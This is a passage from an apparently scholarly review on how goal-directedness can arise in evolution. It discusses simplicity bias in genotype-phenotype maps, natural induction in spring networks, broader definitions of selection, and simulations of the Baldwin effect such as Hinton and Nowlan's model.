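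In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) make the same point by imagining a monkey typing at random. The monkey is extremely unlikely to type 1,000 alternating zeros and ones. But if it is typing into a computer, it only needs to hit the 21 characters of a command that prints "01" 500 times. On a keyboard with M keys, this raises the probability from 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1/M²¹. Genes resemble the command more than the output, because development turns them into a body.

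The general result is an upper limit on P(p), the probability that a random genotype produces phenotype p:

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(p) − b)

K̃(p) is the phenotype's descriptive complexity, an estimate of the length of the shortest description that would generate it. The constants a and b depend on the genotype-phenotype map but not on the phenotype. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit, and ten extra bits lower it about a thousandfold. Complex phenotypes therefore have to be rare, but simple ones can be rare too, because this is only an upper limit.

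Johnston and colleagues tested the idea on 34,287 protein complexes, clusters of proteins that stick together in cells. They measured complexity by the number of different binding surfaces a cluster needs. Among clusters of six proteins, the most common arrangements were far simpler and more symmetric than the full set of possible arrangements.

Selection might have favoured symmetry, so they also simulated evolution in a model where symmetry gave no advantage. Square tiles with sticky edges assembled themselves into flat shapes, and fitness was highest for any shape with exactly 16 tiles. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, only 17, or about one in a million, look the same after a quarter turn. Yet these 17 made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the population. Selection explains why these shapes had 16 tiles, but it cannot explain why symmetry was so common, since every 16-tile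 shape was equally fit.

Natural RNA also fits the pattern. Sequences of 30 letters can fold into about three million shapes, and a database of functional RNA contained 17,603 of them. How often these shapes occur in the database correlated at 0.71 with how often they appeared when random sequences were folded on a computer, without selection. For broader classes of shape at 100 letters, the correlation was 0.92. Martin and colleagues describe a case at 126 letters where all 68 broad shapes known from nature are among the 96 most common out of about 10¹² possible ones. They add that selection is still necessary, because a random sequence with the right shape would probably not do the molecule's job.

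### The arrival of the frequent

A bias in mutations would not matter much if selection always had time to find the best form. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, calculated how long a population has to wait. In a large population with plenty of mutations, the median time until phenotype p first appears is

T = ln 2 / (N L μ φ)

where N is now the number of individuals, L is the length of the genome, μ is the mutation rate per letter, and φ is the fraction of mutations that turn the current phenotype into p. Take 10,000 individuals, a genome of 100 letters and a mutation rate of one in 100,000. The population then produces about ten mutations per generation. If one mutation in a thousand produces p, the wait is about 69 generations, but if only one in a billion does, it is about 69 million. The formula changes when mutations are scarce, but waiting time remains inversely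 proportional to φ.

Simulations of 20-letter RNA supported this. The most common new shapes appeared within about 1,000 generations, but after two billion generations, over 42 per cent of the shapes that a single mutation could have produced had not appeared.

Schaper and Louis then tested which of two RNA shapes would take over a population. Both were fitter than the shape the population started with, but mutations from that starting shape produced one about 45 times as often as the other. The common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter. No single mutation led from the common shape to the rare one, so once the common shape had taken over, the population was stuck on the lower of two fitness peaks. Martin and colleagues found the same effect in biomorphs.

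How much this matters depends on how long variants take to appear. At high enough mutation rates, the population in the contest found the rare shape fairly regularly, and selection could then favour it for its greater fitness. When one shape is many orders of magnitude rarer than the other, even the highest realistic mutation rate may be too low. The wait for a variant to appear is in addition to any limit on how fast selection can then spread it.

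### Recent tests and rival explanations

The 2026 review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* lists a bias towards simple forms among the properties that genotype-phenotype maps share. Most of the evidence for this bias still comes from computer models, and researchers have recently begun to identify where it weakens.

In *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026) replaced the square tiles with cubes. The probability of a structure again fell roughly exponentially with the information needed to assemble it. Symmetry was an imperfect guide to that information, so it is too simple to say that evolution favours symmetry. A straight rod of four cubes has the same overall symmetry as a square of four, but it needs substantially more assembly information because its end cubes have to differ from its middle ones, while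 every cube in the square can follow the same local rule.

Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested a version of the limit for single mutations. It uses the extra information needed to describe the new form given the old one, so a complicated form can easily turn into a similar complicated form. They tried it on five models, including those of ringed seals' teeth and daily biological rhythms. The bias appeared in all of them except perhaps a simple model of protein folding, but the models rarely passed all three of the researchers' increasingly strict tests. The limit gives useful rough estimates, but a biologist who knows how a particular embryo develops should be able to make better ones.

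The theory also covers only some traits. It applies only to traits with a meaningful description length, which an animal's height does not have, and it assumes that a genotype always produces the same phenotype. The unevenness itself may not depend on this second assumption. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* found that some phenotypes are still much more frequent than others when one genotype can produce several. Johnston and colleagues accept that the bias may be weak for traits that many genes affect, which are the traits for which Lande's equation works best.

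Selection may also favour simple forms directly. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues that physical and engineering constraints are often simple, and that the best solutions to simple problems tend to be simple and symmetric. The tile simulation shows that symmetry can arise without being selected for, but it doesn't rule out such selection in the history of real proteins. Agrawal and colleagues treat this as an open question.

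Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, compared silhouettes of whole organisms from 839 living species with 15,389 artificial shapes. They found that life occupies only about 0.04% of the range the artificial shapes cover, though the exact figure is not very informative because it depends on which artificial shapes they chose to draw. Shapes that combine a dense mass with thin, sparse appendages are largely missing from life. Dera and colleagues attribute this to physical, metabolic and developmental limits. Simplicity bias is not an obvious explanation, because they describe many of the missing shapes as simple and regular in organisation.

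The neuroscientists Sebastian Ocklenburg and Annakarina Mundorf made the most direct criticism, pointing out that asymmetry can be useful, particularly in nervous systems. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) agreed in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*. They expect simple forms to evolve early and more complex ones to follow once populations have had time to find them, and random mutations to make structures simpler on the whole. They cite mammal teeth and the leaves of flowering plants as examples. These predictions are valuable because selection for symmetry alone would not obviously lead to them.

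### From form to behaviour

Nearly all of these results are about form, and having a particular shape does not make a tooth or a folded molecule goal-directed. To apply the models to goals, researchers would have to treat a pattern of behaviour as the phenotype. They would generate random genotypes, let each develop into a working agent, start the agent in many situations, and record its end state each time. They could then test which end states are common before selection, and whether populations under selection tend to evolve towards the common ones.

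Johnston and colleagues randomly varied 156 parameters in a model of the yeast cell cycle and examined how the concentration of a key protein complex changed over time. Simple curves were the most common, and the curve of normal yeast was the simplest and most common of all. This is a pattern of activity rather than a shape, but the experiment did not test whether the cycle recovers from disturbances. They also cite work on deep neural networks, in which random parameter settings tend to give simple outputs and training finds those outputs with similar probabilities. Although a network's output can control behaviour, simplicity alone does not make that output a goal.

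Lande's equation needs less modification, because behaviour can be one of the traits. If selection favoured animals that were bold around food and wary of predators, but the same hormones affected boldness in both situations, a covariance of 0.9 would make the two kinds of boldness separate very slowly. For many generations, the animals would take risks near predators without benefit. However, the equation tracks only average boldness and does not describe how an animal steers towards anything.

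The tile simulation suggests how these models could help with under-determination, the problem that many internal mechanisms fit the same selection history. In the simulation, 13 million shapes with 16 tiles were equally fit, and the bias in variation largely determined which of them evolved. Mechanisms that guide an animal equally well in its usual environment might differ just as much in how often mutations produce them. It is only a conjecture that this bias favours the simplest goals, so that plankton evolve to track light rather than to detect predators. A behaviour that is easy to describe may need a complicated brain, and the reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf leaves open whether the bias has shaped brains at all.

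### When development itself evolves

Many biologists would reply that G and developmental bias also evolve, so they cannot constrain selection for ever. Selection uses up heritable variation and mutation replaces it, which changes G. If longer front legs and shorter hind legs remained advantageous, selection would favour mutations that affected only one pair of legs, and the covariance could fall. If it fell from 0.9 to 0, the response to the same selection would be ten times larger. Strictly, Lande's equation predicts change over only one generation, and longer forecasts require G to stay roughly constant.

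This reply is correct, but the bias still matters, because mutations that would let the legs evolve independently have to arise before selection can favour them, and development as it currently works affects how often they do. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly G and developmental bias change compared with the traits. Experimenters have tested this by selecting butterflies for unusual combinations of wing markings.

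Simplicity bias may not hold for development in modern animals. Dingle and colleagues derive a limit on how likely complex forms are to arise, and one of its conditions is that the genotype-phenotype map is itself simple. Otherwise the map, rather than the genotype, may supply most of the information in the final form. Development in a modern animal is the product of a very long history of selection, and model gene networks can store patterns that past selection favoured. In such a system, a complicated form could be easy to produce because most of the instructions for it are already in place.

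## Models of networks that adapt by learning

A gene network that stores patterns from past selection has a kind of memory. Several theorists go further and argue that networks can also arrive at forms and behaviours that selection never favoured, much as someone who has studied a few examples can handle a new one. If they are right, an organism's goals may depend partly on how its parts have adjusted to one another. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from computer models.

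### Two networks with the same record

Watson illustrates under-determination with an artificial neural network small enough to check by hand. Two inputs, A and B, feed two intermediate units, which feed one output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and switches on if the sum passes a threshold. The task is "exclusive or" (XOR), in which the output should be on when exactly one input is on. A single unit cannot do this, but the network can do it in more than one way.

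In one solution, the first intermediate unit detects A without B, the second detects B without A, and the output comes on if either unit does. With suitable thresholds, this network responds when A and B differ by more than 0.5. In another solution, one unit detects that at least one input is on, the other detects that they are not both on, and the output comes on only if both units do. This network responds when the sum of A and B is between 0.5 and 1.5.

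| Input A | Input B | Network that responds to the difference | Network that responds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 1 | 0 | on | on |
| 0 | 1 | on | on |
| 1 | 1 | off | off |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | off | on |
| 2 | 0 | on | off |

The top four rows are the training cases, and both networks get them all right. The networks disagree on the bottom two rows, which were not in the training. Watson's own pair of networks agree on only half of the possible inputs.

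Suppose A and B are the strengths of two smells, and a fruit is nutritious if it has exactly one of them. If an animal's ancestors met only fruits in which each smell was either absent or at full strength, they would have eaten equally well with either network, so selection could not have favoured one over the other. But if a fruit has both smells at half strength, an animal with one network will eat it and an animal with the other will not.

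Which network emerges depends on small differences early in training. If one intermediate unit drifts towards detecting A without B, the other does best by detecting B without A. If it drifts towards detecting either input, the other does best by detecting that they are not both on. Watson concludes that the history of each part, taken separately, cannot explain what the network does, and that its behaviour belongs to the system as a whole. This is right, but someone who knew the starting weights and the training procedure could still predict which network would result. The example also does not show how often each network would arise, which matters because development can produce one solution far more often than another.

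### How selection on gene connections resembles learning

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. Networks that follow this rule can store several patterns and later complete one from a fragment. Watson and others have argued that natural selection changes the connections in a gene network in roughly the same way.

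A simplified model of development shows why. Suppose gene i starts with activity gᵢ and ends with activity

pᵢ = gᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ gⱼ,

where bᵢⱼ is the strength of gene j's effect on gene i. Let sᵢ be +1 if the environment favours high activity in gene i and −1 if it favours low activity, and let fitness rise with the sum of sᵢpᵢ. A small increase in bᵢⱼ then changes fitness in proportion to sᵢgⱼ. Once selection has moved gⱼ in the favoured direction, gⱼ has the same sign as sⱼ, so the benefit has the same sign as sᵢsⱼ. Mutations that strengthen a connection therefore spread when the environment favours the same state in both genes, and mutations that weaken it spread when the environment favours opposite states. This is Hebb's rule, although the mutations themselves are random and nothing in the organism keeps track of the correlation.

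*Natural Induction* (Buckley, Lewens and colleagues, 2024) compares selection on genes that each control one trait to pressing objects into clay. Each new impression wipes out the old one or, at best, averages with it. Connections can store more because they record relations between traits.

Suppose an animal has three body parts with four spots each, and each spot is dark or pale. Past environments favoured three patterns: every part dark, only the second part pale, and only the third part pale. Let sᵢ be +1 if spot i is dark and −1 if it is pale. If the connection between each pair of spots settles at the average of sᵢsⱼ over the three patterns, the connections within a part are 1, those between the first part and the other two are 1/3, and those between the second and third parts are −1/3. During development, each spot takes whichever shade the other spots push it towards.

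A pattern in which only the first part is pale is also stable, although selection never favoured it. The other three spots in that part push each pale spot towards pale with a strength of 3, while the eight spots elsewhere push it towards dark with a strength of 8/3, so it stays pale. The dark spots stay dark by the same margin. Of the 4,096 possible patterns, only eight are stable, those in which all the spots within each part match. Selection favoured three of these, and the other five are new patterns of the same kind.

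The network has in effect learned the rule that spots within a part match. But the first part was dark in all three favoured patterns, so the rule "the first part is always dark" fits them too. A developmental system that followed that rule would have been just as successful in the past, but could never have produced four of the five new patterns.

Similar effects occur in simulations where the connections evolve by mutation and selection. In 2014, Watson, Günter Wagner and colleagues evolved model gene networks whose genes repeatedly affected one another during development. Mutations changed the genes' starting activities and their connections, and selection favoured networks whose adult pattern was close to a target that changed from time to time. A single evolved network could develop into several past targets, depending on its starting activities. It could also restore a complete pattern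 from a damaged start and combine familiar groups of traits in new ways.

Networks can also memorise past targets without learning what the targets have in common. Machine-learning researchers call this over-fitting and reduce it by adding noise or penalising complicated models. In 2017, Kostas Kouvaris and colleagues found that the biological equivalents, a noisy environment and selection for simpler development, helped evolved networks produce suitable new phenotypes. Loizos Kounios and colleagues had reported in 2016 that such networks could avoid low peaks on rugged fitness landscapes and reach fitter phenotypes. Watson sees this work as a partial explanation of how evolution can become better at evolving without selection for future benefits.

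Selection in these simulations favours connections that help in the current environment, or in environments that keep returning. The connections help in a new environment only if it shares the old regularities. The researchers built such regularities into their targets, so the simulations show that networks can exploit regularities, but not how often they occur in nature. The evolved phenotypes were also patterns of traits rather than behaviour, so drawing conclusions about goals from them takes a further step.

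### Natural induction

In gene networks, selection still has to change the connections. Buckley and colleagues asked whether a network could improve without selection, either while it runs or when its parts are made. They simulated masses joined by springs on a flat surface and called the process they found "natural induction". Induction means inferring a general rule from particular examples.

Each spring has a rest length, at which it exerts no force. In most networks the springs cannot all be at their rest lengths together. For example, three masses joined by equal springs can form a triangle with no strain, but a fourth mass on the same surface cannot be at that same distance from all three. Physicists call this conflict frustration. The total energy stored in the springs measures it:

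V = Σ ½k(r − l)²,

where k is a spring's stiffness, r is its current length and l is its rest length. The simulation then repeats three steps:

- The masses move until they reach an arrangement from which no small movement lowers the energy. Friction removes the energy of motion, so they come to rest there.
- While the masses rest, the springs slowly give way. Real springs do this too, and engineers call it creep.
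- A shock scatters the masses to random positions but leaves the rest lengths as they are, and the masses settle again.

Creep follows the equation

dl/dt = c(r − l),

where c is a small constant. A spring with a rest length of 10 that is held at 12 slowly lengthens towards 12, and it does so more slowly as the strain falls. The movement of the masses and the creep of the springs both reduce V. The masses adjust to the springs quickly, and the springs adjust to the masses slowly.

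Buckley and colleagues joined 15 masses, with a spring between about 90 per cent of the pairs. The network settled into many different arrangements from different starts. The researchers then let the springs creep while the masses rested in one arbitrary arrangement. Afterwards, the masses returned to that arrangement from more than 98 per cent of random starts. Creep had lowered the arrangement's energy and widened its basin of attraction, the set of starting positions from which the masses end up there.

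Without any selection, this network has become strongly goal-directed by the working definition, because it reaches the same end state from varied starts. But that end state is just the arrangement in which the masses happened to be resting. With repeated shocks, the springs creep a little in each of many arrangements, and the network stops favouring an arbitrary one.

#### Why the arrangements improve

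This happens partly because low-energy arrangements tend to have large basins. The energy is a sum over many springs, which limits how steep the energy landscape can be, so a deep valley has to be wide. Random shocks therefore land the masses in the basins of low-energy arrangements more often than in those of high-energy ones, and the springs spend more time adjusting to the low-energy arrangements. This makes their basins larger still, so the network visits them more and more.

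That feedback alone would only lead the network back to the best arrangements it had already visited. Buckley and colleagues found that it also reached arrangements with lower energy than any the original springs had produced in the same number of attempts. They explain this by the features that good arrangements share. If two masses usually end up close together in good arrangements, the spring between them shortens, whatever the rest of the network is doing. Many such changes can together widen the basin of an arrangement that combines more of these features than any the network has visited. The coloured spots generalise in the same way.

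Buckley and colleagues tested this in three scenarios. In the first, they connected half of the pairs among 300 masses with springs and let all the springs creep. Creep changes the energy of every arrangement, so they had to restore the original springs and let the masses settle again before measuring the result.

The other two scenarios separated the problem from the part that learns. Perfectly elastic "problem springs" defined the task and never changed. Weaker "learning springs" joined the same masses and could creep. In the version with continuous positions, the learning springs were a tenth as stiff as the problem springs and connected about 99 per cent of the pairs of masses. At first they had almost no effect on where the masses settled. After the last shock, the learning springs crept until they exerted no force, leaving the masses in an arrangement that the problem springs could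 hold on their own. Buckley and colleagues liken the problem springs to an environment and the learning springs to an organism.

In the last scenario, each mass could take only one of two states, and the springs encoded a standard problem, MaxCut. The aim is to divide a network's points into two groups so as to maximize the number, or total weight, of the connections between the groups. No known method solves every large case quickly.

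| Scenario | Problem | Result over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reduce the energy of the network's own original springs | Eight runs ended more than 3 standard deviations from the usual result (median 3.4) |
| 2a | Reduce the energy of separate problem springs | Eight runs ended more than 3 standard deviations from the usual result (average 3.0) |
| 2b | Solve a MaxCut puzzle | Eight runs ended more than 4 standard deviations from the usual result |

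The "usual result" is the average energy that the masses reach without learning. If those energies follow a bell curve, only about one start in 3,000 would do as well as the median run in the first scenario. That is a large improvement, but settling from a random start is a weak baseline. Programmers have better methods for such problems, including simulated annealing, which accepts some steps that raise the energy but fewer of them as it proceeds. The results show that the network improves with experience, but not that it solves problems especially well.

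### Watson's measure of agency

Watson uses the same kind of process to define agency, by which he means a capacity for goal-directed behaviour that comes in degrees. He measures it by how much better a whole system resolves the conflicts among its parts than the same parts would without their present organisation. A researcher lets the system settle with its original connections and records how much conflict remains, then lets it settle with its modified connections and scores the result by the original standard. The more the modification reduces the conflict, the more agency the whole has relative to its parts.

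The original standard matters because otherwise a system could score well by becoming easier to satisfy. If all the springs went slack, no strain would remain, but the network would have solved nothing. For the same reason, the 15-mass network scores low on Watson's measure. It reliably returns to one arrangement, but that arrangement is no better than many others. The 300-mass network does well on both reliability and the quality of its arrangement.

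A system with more agency in this sense will sometimes pass through a worse state on the way to a better one. Watson describes a model of a social network whose members each seek their own advantage and can give more attention to some relationships than to others. At first they get stuck in arrangements that suit some members and frustrate others. After they have adjusted their relationships, the total benefit sometimes falls for a while and then rises above its previous level, although no member is trying to increase it.

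Watson also applies the measure to bodies. If a cell's goal is to survive and divide, multicellular organisation helps cells do this better, since single cells do not normally form colonies of tens of trillions that last for decades on dry land. But the answer depends on how we describe the cells' goal. A human body is very successful at keeping many cells alive, but it does not help most cell lineages continue, because nearly all of its cells belong to lineages that will die with it.

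Watson accepts that the result depends on how we choose the parts and their goals. The measure is therefore useful for comparing two organisations of the same parts, but it cannot establish what a system's goals are. It also does not measure fitness. Lower strain among an animal's parts need not bring it more offspring, and a network inside the animal could settle into a low-strain state that leaves the animal unable to feed. Selection would then act against that kind of network. Natural induction could give an organism a new goal, but selection would still affect whether later generations had it.

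Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025) argue in *Evolution by natural induction* that, in some cases, an adaptation may first arise through natural induction and selection may then act as a memory that preserves it. This resembles the Baldwin effect, except that the adaptation comes from a network inside the organism rather than from a learning animal. The proposal matters for the origin of goals because biologists who looked only at the genes would credit selection with a behaviour that had first arisen within individuals.

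### How general is the effect?

Natural induction depends on a match between the network and the problem. Springs act between pairs of masses, and all three problems in the simulations also consist of constraints between pairs. The information springs record about one good arrangement is therefore likely to apply to others. Buckley and colleagues say it would be easy to construct problems that natural induction cannot solve. If success depended on particular combinations of ten masses, for example, information about pairs might reveal very little.

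They reply that every method of search needs a match of this kind. Natural selection relies on similar genotypes having similar fitness, and on a completely random fitness landscape it would do no better than guessing. This is a fair defence against the charge that the answer was built into the springs in advance. The need for a match also means that the simulations cannot show how widely the effect occurs, because that depends on the problems that real networks face.

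If the shocks come too often, the masses rarely reach a good arrangement. If they don't come often enough, or the springs creep too quickly, the network fixes on one of the first arrangements it visits. The simulations also used heavy friction, which damps oscillations, but many biological systems oscillate. Every spring pulled equally on both of its ends, whereas genes and species often affect each other unequally. Buckley and colleagues suspect that equal interactions are not essential, but they have not tested this.

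### Is it natural selection under another name?

The spring network does not meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. There is only one network, it does not reproduce, and its springs do not copy themselves. Each spring changes in the direction that relieves its own strain, rather than through random changes that are kept if useful.

Evolving gene networks are different because selection acts on the connections in the developing network. Buckley and colleagues suggest that even here it may be more accurate to credit natural induction than selection with the resulting ability to solve problems. This is hard to accept as it stands, since the connections change in a useful direction only because some individuals leave more offspring than others. It would be better to say that selection changes the connections and that the organisation of the network explains why the changes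 generalise. Watson describes an intermediate case, a model of an ecological community in which selection acts only on individuals within each species, yet the community becomes better at resolving the constraints among its members.

Buckley and colleagues also argue that natural induction is a better problem-solver than natural selection if selection amounts to climbing the nearest fitness peak. They add that if evolution does better than that, random variation and selection do not fully describe it. But real populations can escape some peaks, and most biologists would still call the overall process evolution by natural selection.

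Part of the dispute is about the word "adaptation". *Evolutionary biology today and the call for an extended synthesis* (Futuyma, 2017) states the standard view that natural selection is the only known cause of increases in fitness. Buckley and colleagues deliberately define adaptation without mentioning fitness, as an ability to solve problems that improves with experience and goes beyond finding the nearest local solution. The spring network has energy but no fitness, so it can adapt in their sense without contradicting Futuyma's claim.

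#### Arthur's broader definition of selection

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, widens the idea of selection by arguing that adaptation requires neither reproduction nor a population. He starts from Richard Dawkins's example of a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. If someone spins all the wheels once a second, the target phrase will take about 10²⁵ years to appear. If each correct letter stays in place, it will take about ten minutes when the letters have to be found in order. Arthur's formula gives about a minute and a half when they can be found in any order.

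With L positions and b letters, a purely random search takes about bᴸ attempts, while the ordered search takes about b × L. A large population barely helps the random search. With 26 letters, a billion attempts are enough to find a sequence of about 6 letters, and a billion individuals making a billion attempts each can expect to find a sequence of only about 12. The ordered search is faster because it keeps partial successes, which a single lock can do as well as a population of locks.

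Arthur therefore replaces Lewontin's conditions with three of his own:

- The features of some entity vary randomly over time.
- Some of its states last longer than others.
- Variation is slow enough that the entity does not lose its gains faster than it can build on them.

Under Arthur's definition, ordinary natural selection is a special case in which traits last by being copied into offspring. His other cases include Pando, a single-clone aspen grove that has grown for thousands of years, and Gaia, the idea that life and its environment together regulate conditions on Earth. Critics of Gaia have objected that there is only one Earth and it has no offspring, but Arthur's definition removes that objection.

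Arthur claims that his conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, but his argument for this is weak. He points out that the lock meets them and finds its target, though the lock is also convenient in a way the conditions do not include, since every correct letter helps, at least in its turn. On a rugged landscape, a system could vary randomly, have some states that last longer than others, keep its gains, and still get stuck far from any complex adaptation. Arthur himself notes that a path of viable steps may not exist. A state can also last without being useful, as a rock does because it is inert.

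Natural induction does not fit Arthur's conditions neatly. The positions of the masses vary randomly, but each shock erases them, so these changes do not accumulate. Changes to the springs' rest lengths do accumulate, but they follow the strain in each spring and are not random. The shocks do make the sequence of strains random, and Arthur counts neural networks among his examples, so he might apply the conditions more loosely. An older model fits the conditions much better. In the 1950s the cybernetician Ross Ashby described systems that rewire themselves at random whenever some vital quantity leaves its safe range, and stop when it returns. Ashby's systems keep any wiring that works, but as Buckley and colleagues note, they do not get better at finding good solutions.

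Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, widen the definition less than Arthur does, dropping reproduction but keeping the population. Their simulation contains two types of unit, which the environment produces at random. Each unit alters its surroundings so that more of its own type will appear there later. At intervals the researchers wipe out every unit, leaving only the altered surroundings to influence what comes next. The type that alters its surroundings more effectively can still become more common. No new variants arise in the model, so it shows selection among existing types but not the gradual building of an adaptation.

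All these proposals require something to carry the effects of the past forward, whether genes, spring lengths or an altered environment. They differ in how new variants arise. Like Darwin, Arthur relies on random variation and the retention of successes. In natural induction, changes in the connections are directed from the start, which makes it an alternative to selection rather than a broader use of the word "selection".

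### What would count as evidence in organisms?

Watson, Levin and Lewens argue that gene networks, metabolic networks and ecosystems meet the basic conditions for natural induction, because their connections give way under stress and disturbances occasionally hit them. They conclude only that these systems could adapt in this way. Buckley and colleagues do not claim that the conditions are common. There is no direct evidence yet that natural induction has produced an adaptation in a living organism.

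Such evidence would be hard to get because cells divide and die. If a tissue handles a repeated stress better each time, its cells may have adjusted their connections, or the cells that coped badly may have died while the others multiplied. *ELM-CLAIM*, a 2026 framework for judging claims about materials that contain living cells, warns that selection can mimic learning. It distinguishes between behaviour that engineers designed, behaviour that results from selection among subpopulations, and behaviour that emerges from interactions among the parts.

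In a convincing experiment, researchers would therefore have to disturb the tissue repeatedly while preventing cell division or tracking every cell. They would need to show that the tissue settled into better states over time, by a standard fixed in advance, and that some of those states were new to it. The improvement should also disappear when they stopped the connections from changing. Brains meet some of these conditions, since animals learn without replacing their neurons. But natural selection shaped the brain's ability to learn, so learning in brains cannot be evidence that adaptation arises without prior selection. Buckley and colleagues used springs for this reason.

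## Simulations of evolved agents that learn and act

Selection shaped the ability to learn, but learning also affects what selection can achieve. Their effects are hard to separate in animals because nobody can rerun a species' history without learning, but researchers can do this with simulated agents. A simulation can show that a process is enough to produce a result under stated conditions, and it can refute the claim that some other process is necessary. It cannot show how often those conditions occur in nature. Its designers also partly determine the outcome, often by deciding what counts as success.

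### How learning can guide selection

In 1896, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed what is now called the Baldwin effect, in which genes come to support what animals first learned. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) built the first computer model of it in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*.

Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and each connection has its own gene. The gene can be 1 (make the connection), 0 (leave it out) or ? (fit a switch that the organism can set during its life). Only one arrangement of connections is useful, and all the others are equally useless. For simplicity, suppose the useful one has all 20 connections.

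The simulation starts with 1,000 organisms. Each of their genes has a 25 per cent chance of being 1, a 25 per cent chance of being 0 and a 50 per cent chance of being ?. An organism makes up to 1,000 random attempts at setting its switches and stops if it hits on the useful arrangement. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the fitness formula as

F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i)/1000,

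where i is the number of the successful attempt, or 1,000 if every attempt fails. An organism born with the right network scores 20, and one that never finds it scores 1. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents. Each child combines genes from two parents but inherits nothing that they learned.

Without switches, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible genotypes, of which one scores 20 and the rest score 1. Having 19 correct connections is no better than having none, so selection can't favour genotypes that are closer to the solution. Hinton and Nowlan compare the task to finding a needle in a haystack. *How to Shift Bias* notes that 1,000 organisms over 50 generations amount to only 50,000 trials.

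The switches turn this isolated spike of fitness into a slope. Harvey calculated the expected fitness of organisms that have some switches and no wrong genes:

| Genes left to learning | Genes already correct | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 8 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 15 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20 | 20.0 |

An organism with 12 correct genes usually learns the rest sooner than one with 10, so it leaves more offspring, even though neither is born with a working network. Only about three of the first 1,000 organisms could ever learn the right arrangement, because the chance of having no wrong genes is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. Even so, in Harvey's reruns, organisms with nearly the maximum fitness typically appeared between generations 5 and 15, and their genes then spread rapidly. Hinton and Nowlan report that their simulation never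 solved the problem without learning.

The wrong genes soon disappear, but many of the switches remain. Hinton and Nowlan argue that an organism can set a few switches very quickly, so selection hardly favours replacing them with fixed connections. The table supports this, since going from five switches to none raises fitness by only 3 per cent.

Harvey showed that chance also plays a large part. He marked the genes of the first highly successful organism and found that, within ten generations, at least half of the population's genes typically came from it. If that organism had a switch at some position, the switch spread along with the useful genes around it. Random drift could then carry the switch to every organism, and without mutation the fixed version could not return. In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs of 500 generations, the whole population had a switch in at least one position. The spread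 of a switch to the whole population therefore does not show that flexibility at that position was an advantage.

The proportion of switches that survive is uncertain. It was between 6 and 20 per cent in Harvey's runs but levelled off at about 45 per cent in Hinton and Nowlan's original graph, and Harvey could not explain the difference.

### Was learning necessary?

In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) showed that selection could solve Hinton and Nowlan's problem without learning. For over 25 years, many researchers had taken the model to show that it could not. They removed the switches, kept 1,000 organisms and 20 genes, and started with equal numbers of 1s and 0s. In 14 of 100 runs, the correct genotype took over within 150 generations.

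Hinton and Nowlan had argued that mating would break up the correct genotype faster than selection could spread it. In their model, a child takes its genes from one parent up to a random point and from the other parent after it. Suppose the first parent has all 20 correct genes and the second is random. The child is correct only if all the genes it takes from the second parent are correct. The probability is 1/2 if it takes one gene, 1/4 if it takes two, and so on. These probabilities add up to almost 1, and there are 19 possible crossover points, so the average chance is about 1/19. But the correct genotype has a fitness of 20. In 20 matings it produces an average of 20/19, or about 1.05, correct children, which is just enough for it to spread. That calculation includes only matings in which the correct organism is the first parent. If it can be either parent, the expected number of correct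 children in a large population is close to two.

Santos and colleagues also argued that the original numbers suited learning unusually well. An organism in the first generation has an average of ten switches, which can be set in 1,024 ways, and it gets 1,000 attempts. With 30 genes and the same number of attempts, a population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations, however large it was. Without learning, a population of about 10,000 organisms with 20 genes almost always finds the solution.

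The model therefore does not show that learning is necessary, but learning still helps under the original conditions. A population of 1,000 learners can make up to a million attempts per generation. Santos and colleagues estimate that this achieves about as much as testing 100,000 organisms that cannot learn, so about ten attempts are as useful as testing one such organism. Hinton and Nowlan had thought that a single attempt could be almost as useful. Even if it takes ten attempts, learning would save a lot of time for an animal that can try a new movement in seconds but takes a year to raise offspring.

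Cooperation, like learning, can create such a slope. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, kept the 20 genes but replaced learning with cooperation. Organisms met in random groups of four, and a group succeeded if, for each gene, at least one member had the correct version. At first, organisms had six correct genes on average and about one group in 256 succeeded. The average rose quickly to 16 and then more slowly towards 20. By the time it reached 16, a group had a 97 per cent chance of success, so there was little selection pressure to improve the individual members further. Houghton calls the simulation a demonstration rather than a proof. The slow finish resembles the one in Hinton and Nowlan's model, because in both cases another process makes up for the missing genes.

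Hinton and Nowlan expected their argument to apply to development as well as learning, and *How morphological development can guide evolution* (2017) extends it to bodies that change during life. Whether the Baldwin effect has been important in nature is a separate question, and Santos and colleagues found no clear example in which researchers had shown both that a flexible response helped a population and that it later became genetically determined.

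Hinton and Nowlan also built in the ability to recognise success. An organism stops changing its switches when its network is right, so something in it must detect when that happens. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that some traits now fixed by genes may once have been behavioural goals of an organism's ancestors. This ability to recognise success is the most interesting part of the model for the origin of goals, but the model does not explain how it evolved.

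### Inherited evaluations

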